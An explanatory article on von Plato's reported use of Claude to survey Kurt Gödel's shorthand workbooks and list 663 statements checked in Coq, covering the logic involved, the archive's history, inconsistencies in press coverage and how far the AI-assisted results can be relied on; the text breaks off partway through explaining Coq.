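# Claude and the 663 mathematical statements in Kurt Gödel's unpublished workbooks

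## What was reported in November 2026?

In November 2026 Jan von Plato, a logician at the University of Helsinki, told The Guardian that Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, had helped him find 663 mathematical statements in Kurt Gödel's unpublished workbooks. The workbooks are sixteen notebooks from the early 1940s, with 1,009 pages in all, and The Guardian published its article on Friday 13 November, according to Radar Digital's *Claude reveals mathematical results in Gödel's notebooks* (2026).

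Of the 663 statements, Gödel proved some in full, sketched arguments for others, and noted only an idea for the rest. EconoTimes' *Claude Identifies 663 Proof Candidates in Gödel's Unpublished Notes* (2026) explained this and gave von Plato's rough tally, in which about 400 passed a computer check without changes, about 200 needed repair and about 50 were false.

Gödel (1906–1978) trained in Vienna, where he took his doctorate in mathematics in 1929 and attended meetings of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*). He is best known for two theorems of 1931. Logicians had by then reduced mathematical proof to the application of a few mechanical rules, and hoped that such rules could capture all of mathematics. Gödel proved that they cannot. His first incompleteness theorem states that if a system of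 this kind covers elementary arithmetic and is free of contradiction, there are true statements about numbers that its rules cannot prove. Von Plato's *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?* treats this theorem at book length from Gödel's own notes. The second theorem states that such a system cannot prove its own freedom from contradiction. Gödel coded statements as numbers so that he could use ordinary arithmetic to ask whether a statement has a proof, as Bischoff (2026) explains in *How Gödel numbers turn mathematical laws against themselves*. The University of Helsinki's *Project description* traces a direct line from this coding to Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936.

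In 1940 Gödel fled Nazi Austria for Princeton, where he joined the Institute for Advanced Study and became close friends with Albert Einstein, according to Archipel des Sciences' *Pendant 80 ans, les carnets de ce génie des mathématiques ont gardé* (2026). He published very little from then on. His new publications on logic and the foundations of mathematics ended in 1939, according to the abstract of a talk by von Plato in ITEM's *Séminaire Manuscrits scientifiques* (2023), a seminar programme from a Paris institute for the study of manuscripts. He kept working, however, and left thousands of pages of notes on those subjects in an archaic German shorthand. The workbooks therefore come from years when other logicians could see almost none of his work.

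Von Plato belongs to the Helsinki philosophy department and is one of the few people who can read that shorthand. He writes that he owes this ability to his mother, who sent him to the city's German elementary school. Archipel des Sciences reported that he has led a project on Gödel's notes since 2017 with a €2.5 million grant from the European Research Council, the European Union's fund for basic research. Claude became involved only in September 2026. It is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and then produces text in answer to requests, including computer code and mathematical arguments.

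### Some terms from logic

Most of the terms that the story needs fit one small example. Take any collection of things and a relation, "comes before". Lay down two axioms, meaning statements that one accepts as a starting point without proving them:

1. Nothing comes before itself.
2. If *a* comes before *b*, and *b* comes before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*.

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by a rule of logic from the axioms or from earlier steps. For example, suppose that *a* came before *b* and *b* came before *a*. Then by axiom 2, *a* would come before *a*, which contradicts axiom 1. So no two things come before each other.

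A model of some axioms is a mathematical structure in which all of them hold. The whole numbers are a model of these two if "comes before" means "is smaller than", and a family tree is another if the phrase means "is an ancestor of". Axioms are consistent when no one can derive a contradiction from them. The usual way to show this is to produce a model, because a contradiction cannot hold in any structure. Adding a third axiom, that there are two things that come before each other, would make the list inconsistent, because the proof in the last paragraph showed that no two things do.

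The statement "of any two different things, one comes before the other" is true of the whole numbers. It is false of the family tree, where neither of two sisters is the other's ancestor. Anything that can be proved from the axioms is true in every model of them, so the statement can't be proved, because it is false of the family tree, and it can't be refuted, because it is true of the whole numbers. This means the statement is independent of the axioms. The two models establish this, which years of failing to find a proof would not have done.

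Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is the standard list of axioms for sets, which are collections of objects. By one axiom, two sets with exactly the same members are the same set. By another, for any two sets there is a set that has just those two as members. Mathematicians can build nearly all of their subject out of sets. They take 0 to be the empty set, 1 to be the set whose only member is 0, 2 to be the set whose members are 0 and 1, and so on. Unlike the toy example, ZF is strong enough for arithmetic, so by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything). Results about ZF are therefore usually stated on the condition that ZF is consistent.

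The axiom of choice is the principle that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. It is not one of the ZF axioms. Bertrand Russell illustrated it with shoes and socks. Given infinitely many pairs of shoes, the rule "take the left one" selects a shoe from every pair, and ZF is enough to carry that out. The two socks in a pair are indistinguishable, so no such rule is available for infinitely many pairs of socks. With ten pairs, one could pick a sock from each in turn, but with infinitely many this would never finish. The axiom of choice guarantees that a selection exists, though it gives no way of describing it. Mathematicians argued for decades about whether they were entitled to assume the axiom.

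According to the standard history, as given by the mathematics lesson site Axiom Academy, Gödel proved in 1940 that if ZF is consistent, it remains so when the axiom of choice is added. In 1963 the American mathematician Paul Cohen proved the same for the *negation* of the axiom. Together, the two results make the axiom of choice independent of ZF, meaning that ZF can neither prove nor disprove it. Much of the excitement of November 2026 came from von Plato's view that the workbooks show Gödel one step short of Cohen's result about twenty years before Cohen proved it. At least one other logician questions this view.

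A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. To check the short argument about "comes before", a user would type in the two axioms, the claim and the steps that lead to it. The program would reject the proof if the user skipped the appeal to axiom 2. Formal proofs tend to be much longer than textbook proofs. Paulson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check Gödel's 1940 theorem about the axiom of choice well before language models could help, and judged the resulting proof unusually long and not entirely satisfactory.

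Language models have since taken over much of the work. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) describes a complete proof of the second incompleteness theorem for the proof assistant Agda. A researcher used Claude models to produce the proof and wrote none of the code by hand. The paper appeared a few months before von Plato turned to Claude. Gödel had promised a detailed proof of the theorem in a sequel to his 1931 paper, but he never published the sequel. Von Plato's project used a different proof assistant, Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025.

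### How the news spread

Nacer's *Les 1 009 pages inédites de Kurt Gödel enfin révélées* (2026) was online in French on the day of the Guardian article. EconoTimes and Radar Digital followed on 14 November, as did *Опередил науку на десятилетия* (2026) from Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding. Greek, Czech, Ukrainian and Polish reports appeared over the next week or so, and Xataka Ciencia's *El genio Kurt Gödel dejó atrás más de mil páginas de notas* (2026) covered the story in Spanish on 5 December.

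The coverage is extensive but provides very little evidence, because nearly all of it goes back to one interview. EconoTimes, Radar Digital, Life.ru and Xataka Ciencia all credit The Guardian, which Kowal (2026) lists as his only source in *Claude odkrył matematyczne skarby ukryte przez lata*. Other reports are less direct. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект розшифрував 1009 сторінок надскладних записів відомого математика* (2026) took its text from the Ukrainian agency UNIAN and cites the French magazine Science et Vie for von Plato's account, while Archipel des Sciences reposted a piece from the French site Futura-Sciences. The outlets that report 663 statements, or 400 that passed the check, are all repeating von Plato's figures, so they would also repeat any mistake he made.

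The only other expert in the reports, University of Notre Dame logician Joel David Hamkins, could not vouch for the work either. EconoTimes noted that he had not seen the proof that Claude reconstructed from Gödel's notes on the axiom of choice.

Until then, von Plato's project had made its results public through books, talks and specialist meetings, which are listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. The November reports cite a newspaper for the 663 statements, not a research paper or a public list. The University of Helsinki's own account of the project dates from 2019 and does not mention Claude. It confirms that the sixteen workbooks exist and that von Plato was already transcribing some of them. But it gives some 1,200 pages instead of 1,009, and it also differs on the dates, placing most of the notes between the mid-1930s and the mid-1940s.

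Descriptions of the 663 items also changed as the story was retold. Life.ru called them "statements", which is about right, and EconoTimes called them "proof-related entries". Radar Digital called them "possible theorems". Nacer wrote, with a cautious conditional, of hundreds of proved theorems. The Archipel des Sciences piece opens by saying that Claude brought to light 663 unknown theorems, although a list further down the page refers to theorems that Gödel proved, sketched or merely began.

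Some coverage contained two important errors. The first was that Claude discovered 663 new theorems. Kowal's headline was about Claude discovering mathematical treasures and unknown theorems, though the article below it was much more careful. The second error was that AI deciphered the shorthand. The headline of LiFO's *Κουρτ Γκέντελ* (2026) had AI deciphering the notebooks, and InternetUA's had it deciphering 1,009 pages, although the InternetUA article explained that von Plato gave Claude transcriptions he already had. Novinky.cz's *Génius z Brna předběhl svou dobu. AI odkrývá objevy v Gödelových zápiscích* (2026), which emphasized Gödel's birth in Brno, was closer when it described AI as helping with the *understanding* of difficult notes.

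## What are the sixteen workbooks, and what was known of them before?

Gödel seems never to have thrown anything away. When he died in 1978, he left letters, drafts and notebooks, along with his primary-school exercise books, hotel receipts and library slips, according to Hämeen-Anttila's *Gödel on Intuitionism and Constructive Foundations of Mathematics* (2020), a doctoral thesis from von Plato's project. His widow, Adele, gave the papers to the Institute for Advanced Study, which stored them in filing cabinets and moving cartons in a basement. John Dawson, later Gödel's biographer, began cataloguing them in 1982 and finished two years later. Gödel had put most of the items in envelopes and labelled them, so Dawson could keep or restore much of the original order.

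The Institute still owns the rights, but the papers have been on deposit at Princeton University's Firestone Library since 1985. They filled 41 archival boxes, two outsize boxes and seven cartons there, according to the archival description in Penn Libraries' *Kurt Gödel Papers*. A microfilm of nearly the whole collection followed in 1998. Von Plato did most of his work on the incompleteness notebooks from microfilm, which he describes as publicly available. Scholars could therefore have looked at the notebooks for much of the 80 years during which, according to a headline in Archipel des Sciences, the notebooks had kept their secrets. The obstacles were the shorthand and the difficulty of the mathematics.

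### How the workbooks differ from Gödel's other notebooks

Gödel kept several series of notebooks at the same time. He tried out ideas in the workbooks, which he called *Arbeitshefte*. They consist mainly of proof sketches, exercises and long computations, including many failed attempts. When he was satisfied with a proof, he could copy it into another series, *Resultate Grundlagen* ("results on foundations"). This series has four notebooks with 368 numbered pages, and Hämeen-Anttila dates most of it to 1940–1942. The University of Helsinki describes these pages as very readable for anyone who knows the shorthand, with almost no crossings-out.

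The two series overlap. Hämeen-Anttila often found early sketches in the workbooks of proofs that appear in finished form in *Resultate Grundlagen*. That series has been in print since 2023, so any count of what is new in the workbooks has to allow for the overlap.

Gödel kept his philosophical remarks in a separate series of notebooks, known as *Max Phil* (short for *Maximen und Philosophie*). The remarks fill about 1,500 pages, date from 1934 to 1955, and cover subjects from quantum physics to theology. This series also had sixteen notebooks, but one is lost. In six further notebooks, *Logik und Grundlagen* ("logic and foundations"), he mostly summarized other people's results.

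Only the later workbooks date from the early 1940s, although the reports of November 2026 gave that period for the whole set. The first is dated 1934 and the seventh 1 January 1941, so the first six come from the 1930s or 1940, before or just after Gödel's move to America. The last are probably from 1943, with some later additions. Inside the notebooks Gödel often marked only the change of year, so it is hard to say exactly when he had a particular idea.

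Gödel made the workbooks somewhat easier for a later reader to follow by drawing up his own index, writing many of the subheadings in ordinary handwriting, and inserting numbered lists, headed "Progr.", of what he meant to investigate or prove. He marked some of the items as completed. The lists help show what he was aiming at in a given month, which may not be clear from a half-finished calculation alone.

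### How Gabelsberger shorthand works

Franz Xaver Gabelsberger published his shorthand system in 1834 for taking down speech in courts, parliaments and business meetings. According to the University of Helsinki's *Gabelsberger stenography*, about four million people are said to have used it, mostly in southern Germany and Austria, until a new standard German shorthand replaced it in 1924. Gödel learned it at school between 1919 and 1921 and went on using it for private notes, as did many academics of his generation. People who still write shorthand told von Plato that ordinary handwriting feels exasperatingly slow once one has the habit.

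The system saves time in several ways:

- Each letter is a single loop or stroke, and common combinations such as *sch* and *ng* have signs of their own.
- A vowel in the middle of a word usually gets no sign. The writer indicates it by raising or lowering the next consonant, or by rounding off the one before.
- Common prefixes and suffixes, such as *unter-* and *-ung*, shrink to one sign or a short combination.
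- The writer may drop an ending that a reader can work out from German grammar, rather as if someone wrote "three set" in English and left the reader to add the *s*.
- Some very frequent words have a one-sign abbreviation, called a *Sigel*.

For example, these rules reduce the fourteen letters of the German word *Unterscheidung* ("distinction") to roughly four signs, for *unter-*, *sch*, *d* and *-ung*. The *ei* has no sign, so the reader has to work it out from how the neighbouring consonants sit on the line. *Punkt* ("point") needs only one sign because it has a *Sigel*.

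The workbooks are easy to misread. There is no regular punctuation, and one letter can stand for any of several words, so the reader has to choose between them from context. Gödel wrote in pencil, which has faded. In the worst places, von Plato could barely make out a slight groove in the paper when light fell on it from the side. Gödel also crossed out words, half-sentences and whole pages, sometimes leaving an ungrammatical sentence behind. Von Plato has described transcription as "error-bound interpretation and guesswork", and in his 2020 edition he marked the words that he could not read or guess with reasonable certainty. Proper names are normally easy, since the convention was to write them in ordinary letters. But von Plato and Hämeen-Anttila once spent a long time on a word that turned out to be *Brouwersche*, "Brouwer's", which Gödel had for once written in shorthand.

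Von Plato thinks small differences in reading the shorthand seldom have much effect on an English translation. But he warns that scholars who work directly on the unpublished writings need to read the shorthand themselves, because a transcription is not a fully adequate substitute. His warning also applies to Claude, which worked from transcriptions.

### Easy to copy out, hard to understand

The mathematical notes are the easiest to transcribe. Hämeen-Anttila explains that their vocabulary is tiny, with phrases such as "let *x* be a variable" coming up again and again, whereas the philosophical notes may cover almost any subject. The formulas are in ordinary symbols, so someone who knows no shorthand can follow parts of the mathematics.

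Proof sketches can be hard to understand even when they are transcribed correctly. Unlike a philosophical remark, which is at least a complete thought, a sketch may skip steps, rely on a definition from another notebook, or break off because the idea did not work. The reader has to rebuild the argument to find out whether there was one. Hämeen-Anttila was writing a doctorate on this kind of logic, but she still found much of the material beyond her expertise and left it for specialists in the relevant fields to reconstruct.

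Xataka Ciencia and Archipel des Sciences both wrote that von Plato had been advancing at one page a week. This makes more sense as the speed of working out the mathematics than of transcribing the shorthand. At that speed he would have transcribed fewer than 500 of the 1,009 pages between 2017 and September 2026, yet by then he had transcriptions of the workbooks to give to Claude. He and his colleagues had also published an edition of the 368 pages of *Resultate Grundlagen* in the meantime.

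Both outlets also reported that only about six people in the world can still read Gabelsberger, and neither gave a basis for the number. It is probably too low for everyone who knows the system. Scholars have, for instance, transcribed all of the philosopher Edmund Husserl's Gabelsberger notes, in work unrelated to Gödel. Six is a more believable count of the people who read Gödel's own notes. The Helsinki project alone had three (von Plato, Hämeen-Anttila and their colleague Tim Lethen), and there were other readers in America and France. The skill can also be learned. Hämeen-Anttila, who is not a native speaker of German, started in 2017 and could read a variety of texts at a decent speed by 2019.

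### Transcriptions and editions before Claude

The editors of Gödel's *Collected Works* were the first to publish much of his shorthand. Feferman's *The Gödel Editorial Project* traces the edition from its beginnings after Gödel's death to 2003, when the last two of its five volumes appeared. The first two volumes reprinted what Gödel had published himself. The third, in 1995, contained unpublished essays and lectures, and the last two contained letters. Cheryl Dawson, John Dawson's wife, learned Gabelsberger shorthand and did most of the transcribing.

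The editors had also meant to include parts of the workbooks but left them out, as Dawson and Dawson (2005) recall in *Future tasks for Gödel scholars*. The article surveys which shorthand papers had already been transcribed, points out unpublished items that scholars might want to look at, and indexes the subheadings in the workbooks. From 2005, readers could use this published index to find out which subjects Gödel had worked on in each notebook, but not what he had proved about them.

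Scholars studied the philosophical notebooks before the mathematical ones. A group at Aix-Marseille University under Gabriella Crocco worked on them from 2009 to 2013 and released transcriptions of two. An edition of the first notebook appeared in 2019. According to ITEM, systematic study of the mathematical notebooks began in 2017.

Funding for von Plato's project, GODELIANA, began in September 2018, according to the University of Helsinki, and the project's last reporting period ended in August 2024. Most reports say it started in 2017, but that was the European Research Council round in which he applied. *The Gödel Enigma*, an entry in the Finnish research database Tiedejatutkimus.fi, lists the grant as €2,132,993. Most reports give €2.5 million, a figure that probably comes from a second grant, for a project called HERITAGE. LMU (2025), the Munich university that is von Plato's partner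 in HERITAGE, mentioned funding of "up to 2.5 million euros" when it announced that grant in August 2025.

CORDIS's *The Gödel Enigma* describes the five books that GODELIANA had led to by 2024 and a sixth then in press. The first was von Plato's edition of the incompleteness notebooks. Another contains two recovered chapters of an introduction to the foundations of mathematics that Gödel had agreed to write with the Dutch logician Arend Heyting in the early 1930s. Gödel never delivered his part, and most people believed that he had made no progress on it. The two books most relevant to the workbooks are an edition of lectures that he gave in Princeton in 1941 and *Results on Foundations* (2023), which made *Resultate Grundlagen* available in English.

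None of the six is an edition of the workbooks. In his proposal for HERITAGE, von Plato still called all sixteen the most important uncharted source on Gödel, according to CORDIS. He planned first to transcribe and translate them, along with notes by the logicians Gerhard Gentzen and Paul Bernays. In a second phase, six experts from different fields would help interpret the results. In September 2026, von Plato brought a good part of that interpretive work to Claude.

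### What scholars already knew about the contents

**Intuitionism (late 1940 to late 1942).** Hundreds of pages of the workbooks are about intuitionism, the programme of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who wanted to rebuild mathematics from constructions that a person could in principle carry out. Intuitionists don't accept the general rule that every statement is either true or false. They also don't, in general, conclude that something exists just because its non-existence would lead to a contradiction.

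By a standard theorem, infinitely many points between 0 and 1 must crowd together around at least one place. The usual proof finds such a place by repeatedly cutting the interval in half and keeping a half that contains infinitely many of the points. An intuitionist objects that we have no general method for deciding which half to keep, so the proof doesn't actually find the place.

Gödel's interest in this surprised scholars because he described himself as a Platonist, someone who believes that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone can construct them. He published three short, formal papers on intuitionistic logic in 1932 and 1933, then nothing more on it for 25 years. Hämeen-Anttila transcribed parts of workbooks 7 through 10 and used them to trace how Gödel's views changed during those years.

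**The functional interpretation (early 1941).** The best-understood part of the workbooks concerns Gödel's attempt to say exactly in what sense intuitionistic arithmetic is constructive. He replaced each statement of arithmetic with a statement about computable functions. For example, "for every number there is a larger prime" becomes the claim that some computable function *f* turns any number *n* into a prime *f*(*n*) larger than *n*.

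Statements of the form "if P, then Q" are harder. Suppose that P says there is an *x* for which A(*x*, *y*) holds whatever *y* is, and that Q says there is a *u* for which B(*u*, *v*) holds whatever *v* is. Gödel's translation of "if P, then Q" is:

There are functions *f* and *g* such that, for all *x* and *v*, if A(*x*, *g*(*x*, *v*)) then B(*f*(*x*), *v*).

The function *f* turns a candidate for P into a candidate for Q. If some *v* is a counterexample to the new candidate, *g* turns that *v* into a *y* that is a counterexample to the old one. When P and Q themselves contain "if", the functions have to accept other functions as inputs, so Gödel needed a hierarchy of these functions, which logicians call functionals.

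His earliest drafts of this system are in workbooks 7 and 9, as Hämeen-Anttila explains in her introduction to *The Princeton Lectures on Intuitionism* (2021), which she edited with von Plato. He headed them "Gentzen", probably because the idea grew out of Gentzen's first proof that arithmetic is consistent. The second and third pages of workbook 9 also contain a twelve-point plan for the Princeton lectures. Point 11 was a proof that every function in the system can be computed. Gödel never got to it in the lectures. He wrote out a proof in *Resultate Grundlagen* but didn't publish it, and the logician William Howard published one in 1970. Scholars had found this case without AI, and it is an early example of the pattern that made news in 2026, in which the notebooks contain a result that others later proved independently.

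**The consistency of analysis.** Analysis is the theory of the real numbers. Gödel hoped to extend his functionals far enough to prove it free of contradiction, but he failed. Hämeen-Anttila and von Plato believe that this is why he held back the Princeton results, whose main idea he published only in 1958. The HERITAGE proposal names the consistency of analysis as its central theme, and lists intuitionistic analysis and computable functionals among the topics of the workbooks.

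In set theory, a University of Helsinki project description was already referring by 2019 to Gödel's "1942 proof of independence of the axiom of choice" as fact. The most striking claim of November 2026 therefore goes back at least seven years before Claude saw the notes, whether or not the proof is correct. The description also mentions a suggested proof "through the Brouwerian method" that the continuum hypothesis is independent, and calls this proof "still shrouded in mystery". The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The Institute for Advanced Study's bulletin of October 1941 contains a hint about the proof, announcing that Gödel would continue his research on intuitionistic logic and its connection with the continuum problem.

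**Relativity.** Hämeen-Anttila includes the theory of relativity among the topics of the workbooks, but gives no details.

Gödel also assessed his notes himself, in a list he drew up during an illness and headed "My Notes, 1940–1970". The philosopher Hao Wang later published the list, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Documents* reproduces it. One entry describes about 600 clearly written pages of results, questions and conjectures in set theory and logic, "to some extent outstripped by recent developments". He didn't say which notebooks he meant. "Clearly written" fits *Resultate Grundlagen* better than the workbooks, but that series has only 368 pages. Either way, he knew that other people had since published some of what he had kept to himself.

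Much of the rest was known from little more than a heading in an index. In 2020, Hämeen-Anttila expected that transcribing and studying all of Gödel's notes would take decades more.

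## What did Claude do, and what did people do?

The idea of using a language model came from other people. At a conference in France, some computer scientists suggested it to von Plato, according to Xataka Ciencia. InternetUA dates the advice to August 2026. The work then went roughly as follows:

1. In September, von Plato gave Claude his transcriptions of the workbooks, six of his own books on Gödel, and other scholarly literature.
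2. About two days later, he had a document of some 650 pages that explained what was in the workbooks.
3. He checked this document page by page.
4. He asked Claude to list every theorem for which Gödel had written down a proof, a sketch or an idea for a proof. The list had 663 entries.
5. He used Coq to check the listed statements, along with a proof about the axiom of choice that Claude had reconstructed from the notes.

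It isn't clear whether von Plato had finished step 3 before he asked for the list. Archipel des Sciences dates both the document and the list to the same 48 hours, but Radar Digital describes the list as the answer to a later request. The 48 hours therefore probably apply only to the 650 pages.

The six books are probably the ones from von Plato's first European project, which CORDIS lists, though none of the reports names them. They include *Portrait of Young Gödel* (2024), on Gödel's education and first results, and the record of a seminar that he and his professor Hans Hahn gave in Vienna in 1931–32. *Results on Foundations* would have been the most useful for this task, because it contains finished versions of some proofs that Gödel first sketched in the workbooks. With that book, Claude could have completed some of the sketches as Gödel did, but it would then have been harder to tell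 which parts of an explanation came from the workbooks.

### Did Claude read any shorthand?

Claude almost certainly worked from transcriptions rather than from Gödel's shorthand. Life.ru wrote that von Plato gave Claude transcriptions he had already prepared, and Xataka Ciencia, InternetUA, Radar Digital and Kowal also say it used transcriptions. All these reports are based on a single interview with von Plato, but older documents support what he said. According to the University of Helsinki, he was transcribing the later workbooks in early 2019. In the preface to his 2020 edition of the incompleteness notebooks, von Plato explained that he usually wrote the shorthand out in German before translating it into English. This method produced text that a language model could use.

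Some accounts give a different impression. Archipel des Sciences never mentions transcriptions and says the deciphering went at a page a week until von Plato turned to Claude, so readers would naturally conclude that Claude took over the deciphering. *AI Cracked Gödel's Notebooks* (Ganglani, 2026), a personal blog post, says that a trained recognition model transcribed the shorthand and a language model then reconstructed the meaning. None of the reports that list what von Plato gave Claude mentions a recognition model. Ganglani also gets the main mathematical claim wrong, writing that Gödel was supposedly close to a result about the continuum hypothesis. The other reports say it was about the axiom of choice.

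Part of the confusion comes from the word "decipher", which can mean reading a script or working out what a text means. The Ukrainian report from InternetUA uses words with the same root for the transcriptions that von Plato handed over and, in its headline, for what the AI did with the 1,009 pages.

It is harder to tell how much of the workbooks von Plato had transcribed by September 2026. Xataka Ciencia wrote that Claude's document covered the entire contents of all sixteen, which would require a complete transcription. He may well have had one, since he had been working on the later notebooks for over seven years and Hämeen-Anttila had transcribed parts of four. But in his proposal for the HERITAGE grant, which LMU announced only in August 2025, he still described transcribing the workbooks as a future task.

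The page counts don't settle it either. The University of Helsinki's figure of about 1,200 pages may be a loose estimate, or it may include pages that Gödel left blank. Alternatively, 1,009 may be the number of pages von Plato had transcribed, in which case Claude never saw about a sixth of the material. A published transcription would resolve this.

### What took a week per page?

The outlets also disagree about what went so slowly. Kowal took "a page a week" to be the time needed to read a page of shorthand. EconoTimes wrote that human *review* advanced at that speed, and added that people needed about a year to read 50 pages. InternetUA also has the figure of 50 pages a year. The two figures describe the same speed, and they lead to nearly the same total:

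- At one page a week, 1,009 pages take 1,009 ÷ 52 ≈ 19.4 years.
- At 50 pages a year, they take 1,009 ÷ 50 ≈ 20.2 years.

Transcribing went faster than this, so the slow part must have been understanding the notes. *Gödel on Many-Valued Logic* (2021) gives an idea of the work that remains after a passage is transcribed. It discusses a workbook passage in which Gödel tried out a new kind of "and" and "or" for logics with more truth values than true and false. To put the passage in context, the paper first covers Jan Łukasiewicz and Emil Post, who started the subject around 1920, and compares how different logicians defined the basic operations. It then discusses the one paper Gödel published on such logics.

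The Helsinki team had not been working steadily through the workbooks since 2017. When von Plato summarized the project for a Paris seminar in October 2023, the abstract published by ITEM covered the finished results in *Resultate Grundlagen* and how Gödel found his famous theorems, but did not mention the workbooks.

It is therefore misleading to say that Claude did twenty years of work in two days. The twenty years are a projection of how long it would have taken to understand the notes at the old speed. The two days came after years of transcription and don't include the checking that followed. Von Plato had also planned to bring in six experts to help with the interpretation, who would have needed a little over three years if each had managed a page a week. Two days is still extraordinarily fast for a first draft of that interpretation, and von Plato said the result left him speechless.

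### Could Claude take in everything at once?

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short English word is usually one token, while a long German compound or a formula may take many. The model's context window is the number of tokens it can work with at once, including the request, any documents and its own answer.

Nobody has published a word count for the transcriptions, so any estimate of their length is rough. Suppose that a notebook page, once written out, has the equivalent of 200 to 400 words, and that German text mixed with logical symbols needs about two tokens per word. The calculation is then:

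- **The workbooks:** 1,009 pages at 400 to 800 tokens each come to between 0.4 and 0.8 million tokens.
- **The six books:** at 250 pages per book and 600 tokens per page, they add about 0.9 million.
- **Claude's explanation:** 650 pages at the same density come to about 0.4 million.

Anthropic began offering a Claude model with a context window of a million tokens in 2025. On these assumptions, the transcriptions would have fitted into that window, but the transcriptions and the books together would not, even without the other literature. The 650 pages are also far longer than a model's usual single reply. Claude therefore probably read the material in portions and wrote the explanation in stages, keeping notes or searching the files as it went.

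This is an inference, because the reports don't identify the version of Claude. They also don't mention whether von Plato used an ordinary chat window or a setup in which Claude could open files and work on its own for hours. A newer model with a larger context window might have handled everything at once.

Archipel des Sciences credits the AI with holding thousands of pages in memory at once and linking ideas from years apart. If Claude instead worked in portions, many of its links between distant notebooks depended on its own notes. If it left a small remark in workbook 3 out of those notes, it would no longer have that remark in view when it reached workbook 12, unless it went back to look.

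### Why the task suits a language model

Even with that limitation, a language model is well suited to looking for connections across a thousand pages. The workbooks contain more than 500,000 pairs of pages, and any pair might hold a definition and its use, or two attempts at the same proof. A human reader has to remember the earlier passage or find it through an index. Gödel's index and the one the Dawsons published are organized by subject, so they are little help if he returned to an idea under a different heading. A language model can compare passages by what they are about, even when the wording and symbols have changed.

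The axiom of choice is the best example so far. By von Plato's account, Gödel's argument failed because of one incorrect definition, which he had formulated correctly two years earlier. To repair the proof in Gödel's own terms, a reader has to notice that the earlier passage contains the correct definition. Von Plato seems to have had something like this in mind when he told The Guardian, as Radar Digital quotes him, that "the AI can connect all the parts of a thousand pages".

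### What could go wrong in the 650 pages?

The same ability can produce false connections. Suppose Gödel used the letter *K* for one class of sets in 1940 and for another in 1942. A model looking for links might treat the two as the same and use the earlier definition to explain the later passage. The explanation could be clear, and a reader would discover the mistake only by going back to both passages.

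Gaps in the notes are a more serious problem. A model that has to explain an unfinished sketch will tend to fill in what is missing, and if it is good at mathematics, its additions will often be correct. The result is a valid proof that Gödel may never have had. Checking the mathematics won't reveal correct additions, so someone has to compare each step with the notes.

Claude also knows later logic, because its training text would have included work from the decades since Gödel wrote the workbooks. According to Archipel des Sciences, it found several anticipations of results from the 1970s and 1980s. Some of these may be real, as Gödel's work on computable functionals shows. But a reader who already knows a famous theorem can mistake a vague remark from 1942 for an early version of it, as human historians also do. A useful test would be to give a logician the transcribed passage without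 naming the later result, and ask what the passage proves.

Mistakes in the transcriptions would also carry over into Claude's work, because Claude could not check the faded pencil for other possible readings. If a misread word made an argument fail, Claude might have attributed the mistake to Gödel, or changed the word without saying so to make the argument work.

Von Plato's review was the main protection against all this. He was better placed than almost anyone to do it, because he knew the notes, could return to the shorthand, and had written the books that Claude was using. But even if the document was ready in the first days of September, he had only about ten weeks before the Guardian article of 13 November. To finish by then, he had to check about 65 pages of explanation a week, covering about 100 pages of Gödel's notes, when the old speed was one page of notes a week.

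Some of that difference is reasonable, since following a written-out argument is much easier than reconstructing one from fragments. He still cannot have gone through every argument as thoroughly as he used to. This kind of review is also more likely to catch mistakes in the document than to reveal what Claude left out, because finding omissions would require him to reread the workbooks. The reports don't give the number of corrections he made, which would be the most direct evidence of how reliable the 650 pages are.

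InternetUA credits von Plato with transferring the reconstructed proof into Coq, and Archipel des Sciences says he submitted the results to it, but neither explains who wrote the formal versions that Coq needs. Formalizing 663 statements in ten weeks would mean more than nine a day, on top of the review. Nobody could write formal proofs by hand that quickly, so Claude or another AI model probably wrote most of the code.

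### Which results are public?

As of early December 2026, the 650-page document, the list of 663 statements, the Coq files and the transcriptions that Claude worked from don't appear to be public. No research paper on the work seems to have appeared either. Hamkins, the Notre Dame logician, had to comment on the reconstructed proof without having seen it.

Publishing the Coq files would let anyone run them again and see exactly which statements they prove. With page references for the 663 statements, the few other people who read Gödel's shorthand could compare a sample with the microfilm. The record of von Plato's exchanges with Claude may be just as important to publish. Hamkins asked how much of the reconstructed proof is Gödel's and how much is Claude's, and comparing that record with the transcriptions would show which steps Claude added.

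## What are the 663 statements, and what does a check in Coq show?

Claude's list of 663 statements works out at about two for every three pages of the workbooks. Von Plato checked the statements in Coq and gave The Guardian rounded results:

| Result of the check | Statements | Share of 663 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified as stated | about 400 | 60% |
| Verified after a repair | about 200 | 30% |
| False | about 50 | 8% |
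| Unaccounted for | 13 | 2% |

The rounded figures add up to 650. The difference of 13 may be due to rounding, or it may include statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Either way, few statements, if any, remain open. This is surprising because Gödel had only an idea for some of the 663, and von Plato and Claude had about ten weeks to settle them all.

Claude may be very good at finding proofs, or "verified" may not always mean that a proof was finished. InternetUA described about 400 theorems as *transferred* to Coq without changes, and a user can enter a statement in Coq and leave the proof for later. But EconoTimes and Radar Digital both wrote of verification, so finished proofs are the more natural reading.

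The repairs were of two kinds. Kowal wrote that about 200 statements needed either more precise wording or extra assumptions.

Gödel sometimes wrote *falsch* ("false") in the margin next to the false statements, according to InternetUA. In those cases he had tried out an idea and seen that it was wrong, so they aren't mistakes in the usual sense. A false statement that he believed would tell historians more. None of the reports gives the number of statements he marked.

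The total of 663 also depends on how Claude divided the notes. If Gödel used four smaller results to prove a theorem, Claude could have counted one statement or five. If he returned to the same theorem in three notebooks, Claude could have counted it once or three times. Claude might well have produced a different total if asked again.

### How does Coq check a proof?

In Coq, every object belongs to a type. The number 3 belongs to the type of whole numbers, and the operation of doubling belongs to the type of functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. Statements are types too, and the objects that belong to a statement are its proofs:

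- A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made up of a proof of A and a proof of B.
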